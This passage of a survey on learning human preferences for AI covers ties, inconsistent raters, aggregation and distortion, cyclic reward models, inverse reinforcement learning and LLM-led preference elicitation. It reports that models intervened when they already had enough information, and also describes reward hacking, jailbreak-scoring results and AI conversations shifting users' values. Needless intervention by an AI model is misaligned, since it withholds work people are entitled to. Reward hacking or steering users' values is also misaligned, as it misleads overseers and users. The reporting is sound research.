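where k is greater than 1 and a tie gets whatever probability is left over. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a video generator, uses a model with ties and sets k to 5. By Rao and Kupper's formula, two videos with equal scores would then tie two thirds of the time. If one scored 3 points more, it would win 80% of the time and tie 19% of the time. The standard model often gives tied videos quite different scores, while this one keeps their scores close together.

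It is less clear how much this improves the final system. *RENEW* (2026) found no consistent benefit from including ties, but its experiments used small planning puzzles in which a program made the comparisons and a tie meant that two predictions were equally wrong.

People may also call a tie because each option is better in a different way. *EditReward* (2025), which scores edited images, observes that this is often true of images tied in overall quality. For example, one may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. This may be closer to incomparability than to indifference, because a slight improvement to one image need not settle the choice. A single "tie" button records both cases the same way. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had a separate "I don't know" answer, and a reward model would need a similar distinction in its data to learn which pairs people cannot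 rank.

### Do the people rating AI outputs have stable preferences?

The Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent answers as random variation around a stable preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who judge AI outputs often have no stable preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's answers. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions even when they have no opinion.

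Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two public datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. People rated chatbot replies in PRISM, and 100 people rated how harmful prompts were in PluriHarms. The researchers used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Inconsistent pairs made up 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). The median person was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

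These rates are less certain than they look. A check on PRISM with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of pairs gave 54.9% instead of 19.9%. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks for pupils' personal details. The researchers later classified about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings as differences in the direction they expected.

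The three pairs with the same meaning are better evidence. On these, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different ratings to exactly the same reply from the same model:

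- They judged that 25 were *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no preference to report. Someone rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- Four looked like misunderstandings or carelessness, such as a rating of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question.
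- One seemed to be a genuine but unsettled opinion.

These categories are interpretations, and the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, so the numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are. PRISM participants also often rated several models' replies side by side, so a greeting's rating may have depended on the other replies shown with it.

#### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

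Ghafouri and colleagues gave each person in PluriHarms an inconsistency ratio to see whether inconsistency affects the overall result. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much a person's ratings varied within each theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within themes as in random sets. Most people had a ratio below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

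The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to filtering out inconsistent people.

They also report that filtering changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure is hard to trace. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view, counting any rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives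 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

The direction of the effect matters more than its exact size because, if inconsistent raters are also more lenient, their errors won't cancel out as developers collect more ratings. But the ratio may not measure only inconsistency. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts within a theme will have varied ratings, while someone who rates nearly everything in a dangerous theme close to 100 will look consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

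Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They found no demographic or psychological trait that could identify inconsistent people in advance. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, while RLHF typically uses comparisons. People can rank two replies the same way each time even if they use the rating scale differently. *PluriHarms* (2026) used only raters based in the United States, who judged English prompts rather than a model's replies.

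Checking each person's answers for consistency also can't reveal that people understand a question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both are consistent, but a reward model trained on their pooled answers learns from two different standards.

### Many people, one score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Some made-up utilities show the problem:

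| Reply | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Grant information | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

If all students choose the reply that is more useful to them, 80% of the comparisons favour essay tips. The reward model therefore scores essay tips about 1.4 points higher, and training then steers the chatbot towards giving everyone essay tips. Grant information would have been better on average, because the low-income students would gain far more from it than the others would lose. The comparisons don't capture this difference because they record which reply each student prefers but not by how much.

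With more than two replies, the reward model can rank one reply above another that most people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if people compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though most people prefer A to B.

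That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But it also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The comparisons may also be too limited to show what people want. If half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, people split evenly on every pair. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. With one comparison from each person, no method can tell these two populations apart, although everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind, and says that developers need rankings of at least three replies to identify the preferences in a mixed group.

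#### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the reply or are judging it by different standards.

They tested this on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one. The reward models then scored pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. A standard reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher than the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply. One trained on both sets of data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

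Their best method scored each reply near the bottom of its predicted range, so a reply had to do well by both standards to get a high score. It gave the harmful reply the higher score for 13.4% of the jailbreaks and was almost as good at judging helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). Predicting a range didn't help by itself. When they scored replies by the average of the same model's range, the harmful reply got the higher score 32.1% of the time.

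### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility pooling people's comparisons loses in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve and the average utility of the model that a training method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility, on average, that they could have had.

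In one model, each person's utilities are between 0 and 1, and people choose by their own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter β that determines how reliably they pick the better reply. Some unreliability is useful because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes carry information about how much they care. With β = 1, the high-income students would choose essay tips 52% of the time and the low-income students 31% of the time, so grant information would win 52% of the comparisons overall. With β = 10, people rarely make mistakes when they care a lot, and essay tips would win 58% of the comparisons.

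Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited people. To see why, take β = 5 and a large set of replies, one of which is special. For about 20% of people, the special reply is worth 1 and the others nothing. For everyone else, it is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.1. With these numbers, every pair of replies splits evenly, so the comparisons give no clue which reply is special. Its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others, so a method that can only guess may lose a factor of about 2.5.

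*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It doesn't give replies scores. Instead, it looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model:

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
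|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the trained model has to stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular reply that the original model almost never writes. Those comparisons dominate the reward model's training, and it ranks the other two replies in the wrong order. The trained model can't switch to the popular reply, so it gives the worse of the other two. It is unknown whether RLHF's distortion can be this large when the comparisons come from replies that the original model usually writes.

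All these bounds describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. They also assume that one person's utility of 0.5 means the same as another's, but people's choices cannot establish this.

Giving different people different replies can avoid some of the loss. If the chatbot knew which students had low incomes, it could give each student the more useful reply and raise average utility from 0.60 to 0.68. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that gives every group on a list the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

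The four-coffee case is much simpler than open-ended conversation, and the developer has to choose the groups in advance. If group membership doesn't predict what people want, the worst case is no better than before. *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, which gives some reason to expect a benefit.

### Reward models that allow cycles

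Even if each person has a transitive ranking, a group's majority preferences can form a cycle. This happens with three people if each has a different one of the rankings that the professor choosing a meeting place had on different days. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a single score can represent majority preferences exactly when those preferences contain no cycle.

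Huang and colleagues add a cyclic part to the ordinary score. In the simplest version, each reply also has a position on a circle and gets a bonus against replies less than half a turn ahead of it. Three replies with equal scores, spaced evenly round the circle, would then each beat the next about 70% of the time.

On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick out good replies, this method raised accuracy from 55.93% to 57.63% with a small language model and from 70.10% to 70.95% with a larger one. These gains are too small to show much. On the part of the test about equally good answers, the larger model's improvement from 73.53% to 74.51% amounts to one more correct item out of 102. In another version of the larger model, removing one of the method's components raised accuracy by 0.58 points. The test also includes mathematics and factual questions, so better accuracy doesn't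 show that the model has captured real cycles in people's preferences.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, where a language model learns to exploit flaws in its reward, for instance by writing longer replies because the reward model scores them higher. Their reward model compares replies on three dimensions learned from the data, and can represent cycles. During training, they rescale the dimensions so that none can dominate. If the language model starts to exploit one dimension, the system reduces that dimension's weight.

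An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way won 56.5% of its comparisons with a set of reference replies, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and adjusted for length. The same model trained by reinforcement learning on a single score won 41.9%.

Allowing cycles doesn't explain this gain by itself. When Umer and colleagues used the same type of reward model with two older training methods, it did worse than a single score. With one of those methods, it got 39.5% against 42.6%. The gain therefore seems to come from keeping the dimensions separate during training. A language model judged the replies, so people might not prefer the new ones by the same margin.

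### Are preferences the wrong target?

Some critics would object even to better reward models, because they think AI systems should not aim at preferences at all. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering mixes people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure from others, and her ordering is the same either way. A recommender system that learns from clicks can similarly treat compulsive scrolling as a wish to connect with friends.

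They also object that an ordering leaves out people's reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because it helps people find the truth, and another ranks moderation higher because it protects people's dignity. From the rankings alone, this looks like a difference in taste. The groups can discuss their reasons, and an agent could apply those reasons to a new case that nobody has ranked.

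Economists have proposed corrections, such as ignoring choices influenced by addiction or asking what people would choose if fully informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and a preference ordering can't settle that. They want AI systems to use *thick models of value*, which describe what people care about, why, and how their values support one another. An assistant asked for health advice might then learn that the user wants vitality and joy, not just a longer life. Edelman and colleagues concede that such models are still mostly theoretical.

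A defender of preferences can answer that any other standard must also come from someone. Edelman and colleagues themselves call for ways to elicit people's values. A person's account of her values is also an answer to a question, so the question's wording and her mood may influence it. If she says she values friendship but spends every evening scrolling, somebody has to decide whether to believe her statement or her behavior. An assistant helping her write to a grieving friend may have to weigh honesty against kindness, so it still needs to know how she would compare them.

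Edelman and colleagues have a good response to part of this, which is that there are far too many possible comparisons to ask about, so anyone who elicits preferences must already have some idea of what people care about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, an agent has to know to ask about telling an unwelcome truth or keeping a promise under pressure. CP-nets and additive utilities also reduce the number of questions needed by assuming that preferences have a certain structure, but that structure describes how attributes combine, not why people care about them.

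## Can behaviour or conversation replace comparison questions?

People reveal a lot about what they want even when no one asks them to compare options. An agent could watch what a person does and infer her preferences, or talk with her in ordinary language and work out the comparisons itself.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a developer usually writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program searches for behaviour that earns the highest total. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for it in 2000.

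Suppose a commuter can take a motorway with a $5 toll or a free back road. She takes the motorway when it saves 10 minutes but not when it saves 6. If she always does what is best for her, the agent can infer from these choices, without asking her anything, that a minute is worth between 50 and 83 cents to her.

Real journeys consist of many choices, and one turn may make sense only because of the next. A common method starts with a guess at how much the commuter cares about time, money and so on, then repeats three steps:

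1. It works out how someone with those priorities would drive.
2. It compares how often this imaginary driver and the real one use each road.
3. It adjusts the priorities to bring the two closer together.

The method allows for mistakes by assuming that she is *noisily rational*, meaning she chooses each route with probability proportional to eᵛ, where v is the route's total reward. With only two routes, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

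Copying a driver's turns would be simpler than learning her preferences, but an agent that only copied her would have no route to follow if the motorway closed. If it has learned how much she values her time, it can find a new route. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have used reward functions learned from expert drivers to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

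### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as when doubling every reward leaves the preference ordering unchanged. The agent can remove other ambiguities by watching the person in more situations, such as days with different tolls. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that no amount of watching can remove, because the agent doesn't know how good people are at getting what they want.

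Suppose a woman can either scroll on her phone or call a friend each evening, and she always scrolls. All three explanations in the table fit her behaviour.

| What she values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling more than calling | Picks what she values most | Scrolls |
| Calling more than scrolling | Picks what she values least | Scrolls |
| Both equally | Scrolls regardless of what she values | Scrolls |

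The second row pairs the opposite goal with a planner that always fails, so the two reversals cancel out. If the agent starts by thinking that the first two explanations are equally likely, it will still think so after a thousand evenings, because both predict with certainty that she will scroll. Yet they call for opposite actions, since the agent might look for better videos if the first is true but should hide her phone if the second is.

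Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes both the person's goal and her way of choosing. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the way of choosing turns the first explanation into the second, and this hardly lengthens the program. The result assumes a programming language in which basic operations like this are short.

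Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanation. One of the shortest explanations of a person's behaviour is that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to describe her mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation needs so many such facts that it must be longer than the unrealistic ones, but they don't prove this part.

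### Assumptions, further evidence and questions

Hardly anyone believes that people reliably pick what they value least, so an agent can rule out the second row by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and stress that they cannot come from observation alone. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

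More ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose scrolling is worth 3 points to her in the evening, but she loses 4 points the next day because she sleeps badly, while calling her friend is worth 1 point. Calling is then better by 2 points. If she gives the next day only a quarter of its proper weight, scrolling seems to her to be worth 3 − 1 = 2 points. If her choices are also noisy, she will scroll on 73% of evenings. An agent that allows only for random mistakes would conclude that scrolling is better for her by 1 point.

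An agent that knew about her impatience could correct for it. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues developed methods that infer people's preferences together with biases such as impatience. But she would make the same choices if she really cared only a quarter as much about the next day, and then scrolling wouldn't be a mistake.

A wrong assumption about people's mistakes usually leads to a wrong conclusion about their preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function. The paper proposes learning the link between behaviour and rewards from data instead, but this requires training examples for which researchers already know what the person wanted. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people's behaviour stays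 the same over time. A commuter who is new to a city may take a slow road only because she hasn't discovered the fast one, and switch once she does.

Other evidence can help. If the woman leaves her phone in another room before dinner, she probably regards scrolling as a mistake. She might also say so. But speech is behaviour too, and someone who always acted against her preferences would also misreport them, so the agent has to assume that her statements are more reliable than her habits. If it assumes that people describe their preferences correctly 90% of the time, one statement that she would rather call her friend raises the probability that this is true from 50% to 90%. Armstrong and Mindermann warn, however, that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

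An agent can also remain uncertain and ask before it does anything drastic. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences but assumes that only she knows them. It therefore has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept corrections. As with minimax regret, this works only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. If it has ruled out impatience from the start, each evening of scrolling makes it more certain that she likes scrolling best, and it will eventually stop asking.

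### Learning what people's values mean

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to learn what a value such as comfort means in practice, and then behaviour to learn how much weight each person gives it.

One of their tests simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency to different degrees. From 7,000 comparisons of journeys, the program learned the three values well enough to reproduce every preference it was tested on. The task was easy because the program received each road's fuel use, discomfort and travel time as inputs. The other test simulated firefighters who weighed professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. Their values depended on the situation in more complicated ways,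 but the program still got about 99% of preferences right after 10,000 comparisons.

The program then found weights for the firefighters that reproduced their behaviour almost exactly. However, the simulated firefighters were noisily rational, as the method assumes, and the researchers gave the program a complete description of their behaviour instead of a sample. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on people whose mistakes follow a pattern.

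Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) went back to comparisons for both steps in a follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a reward function learned from behaviour may separate the best actions from the rest without ranking the rest correctly. Their program sorts people into groups with similar weights and keeps collecting comparisons as it learns how to act for each group.

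With 15 simulated firefighters, the groups' weights matched individuals' preferences on 96.8% of test comparisons, compared with 91.5% for an earlier method without the extra questions. With 28 simulated drivers, the figures were 90.8% and 77.1%. But each firefighter had to give about 300 judgements before the extra questions began, far more than most people would tolerate.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

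A conversation lets people answer in their own words, and the agent doesn't need a fixed list of attributes before it starts. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes. Depending on the group, it asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions or made up examples for people to judge. It then predicted their answers to new questions about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

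The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and participants found them no more demanding than writing. With only 20 to 30 people per group, many of the differences were not statistically significant. In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A question about a .edu address could have revealed this earlier.

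GPT-4 chose its questions without any explicit calculation of what it still needed to know. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added one in a system called OPEN:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. A separate program keeps a probability distribution over the weight the reader gives each feature. It considers pairs of imaginary articles with two features each and picks the pair that should reveal most about the weights.
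3. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question with examples.
4. The program updates the distribution after each answer.

If a reader answers without error and the program assigns equal probability to her choosing either article, her answer provides one bit of information. If the program already assigns 90% probability to one of them, her answer provides only about half a bit on average.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real New York Times articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of the version in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons. OPEN also learned more than GPT-4 did from answers to the same kind of question, which suggests GPT-4 was poor at tracking how much each feature mattered. GPT-4 did much better with open-ended questions, but still not as well as OPEN. People's own rankings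 of the ten features poorly predicted which articles they chose.

Both studies used a model far weaker than current ones. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) later tested a similar idea on more people, using a few comparisons to pick replies that suited each user. Half of its 960 participants played a character, and the other half followed their own preferences. Sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes, and the improvements seen with simulated users also appeared with real people.

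Other recent systems choose questions more selectively. *VISTA* (2026) picks the survey questions that should reveal most about the answers it has to predict, rather than about the person in general, and it stops earlier for some people than for others. This is close to choosing questions by value of information. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combines conversation with a similar method to recommend investments. Its recommendations had lower regret after the first few questions than those of a language model alone, but all the investors were simulated. Simulated people can be misleading. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers about articles and email addresses but not about stealing bread.

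#### When the interview changes the answer

A conversation may also influence the preferences it is supposed to reveal. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two groups, one that GPT-4 had interviewed and one that had written a paragraph. They found no difference in how often the two groups answered yes to each test question. But comparing averages would miss changes that went in opposite directions for different people.

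*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversation with an AI system temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. Participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. A control group read a fixed reply from an AI system. An agent that learns someone's preferences by talking to her may therefore benefit from checking them again on another day.

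### Typical preferences and a person's own

A language model is trained on so much text about people that it can predict many preferences without asking. If nine in ten travellers prefer a direct flight, an agent that assumes this will be right 90% of the time and save everyone a question. But if there are twenty such preferences and they are independent of one another, only about 12% of people have the typical preference every time, so the agent will be wrong at least once about everyone else.

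The agent may also hold on to a typical preference after someone has contradicted it. Suppose it believes that 95% of people prefer a window seat and that 10% of answers are mistakes. A traveller says she prefers the aisle. By Bayes' rule, the agent puts the chance that she really does at

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32,

so it would still book the window. If she gives the same answer again, and any mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 81%. The calculation is correct if the agent's beliefs are, but it will annoy people with unusual tastes. One of Handa and colleagues' participants complained that the chatbot missed much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". The researchers, too, found that the model relied too heavily on its prior beliefs about users.

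OPEN avoids part of this problem. It uses GPT-4's knowledge to guess which features matter most, but assumes nothing about whether a reader likes or dislikes them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) suggests that this division is sensible. The researchers trained an assistant on conversations with simulated people and then tested it on 34 real ones, who preferred its personalised replies 62% of the time. They concluded that learning from a population can show which aspects of a reply people care about, but not whether each person wants more or less of them.

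An agent can also show people what it has inferred about their preferences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that puts these inferences into plain language so that people can edit them. The researchers tried it with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. People may still accept a plausible description that isn't quite right.

### Does the missing preference matter?

An agent that asks good questions still has to know when to ask them. For the benchmark *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li and colleagues built tasks with a missing preference by removing one comparison from a complete ranking, which left two possible rankings. A model should ask only if no option is acceptable under both. Because the tasks came in matched pairs, a model could not do well just by asking whenever something was missing.

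Like GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly went wrong by intervening when it didn't need to. Of its 551 errors, 468 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. The models were much better at recognising when they needed to ask a question or change the constraints. In a separate test of 540 such tasks, Astra asked for the right thing, used the reply and reached a correct final action 99% of the time.

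Claude's results also depended on the prompt. On a set of 2,160 tasks, it made the right decision 85.7% of the time under the original prompts. This rose to 90.6% when the prompt specified what each kind of reply had to contain, and to 94.2% when Claude also had to give evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking. Giving this evidence is much the same as checking whether the missing preference matters, but that can't fully explain the gain, because Astra did slightly worse on the missing-preference tasks when it had to give evidence. Reminding the models that they could intervene made little difference.

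These tasks state every preference except one. A real traveller doesn't provide such a list, so an agent may not know to ask whether she minds flying in a small plane.

### Instructions as evidence

Companies that deploy agents have to decide how much weight to give a user's instructions compared with everything else a model knows about her. OpenAI revised its answer on October 29, 2026, when it updated the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. It says that models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section explains how conversations, memories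 and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

This assumes that people usually ask for what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It also partly protects people with unusual tastes. If the traveller asks for an aisle seat, the agent should book one, however many other people prefer the window.

The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions. Suppose she asks for the cheapest flight to a conference where she is speaking at nine in the morning, and the cheapest flight lands at eleven. She wants to save money but presumably also wants to give her talk, so the agent should point out the problem before it books anything. It is less clear what the agent should do if the flight lands at eight, because she may have accepted the risk of a delay or may not have thought about it.

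In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants its models to do in difficult cases.
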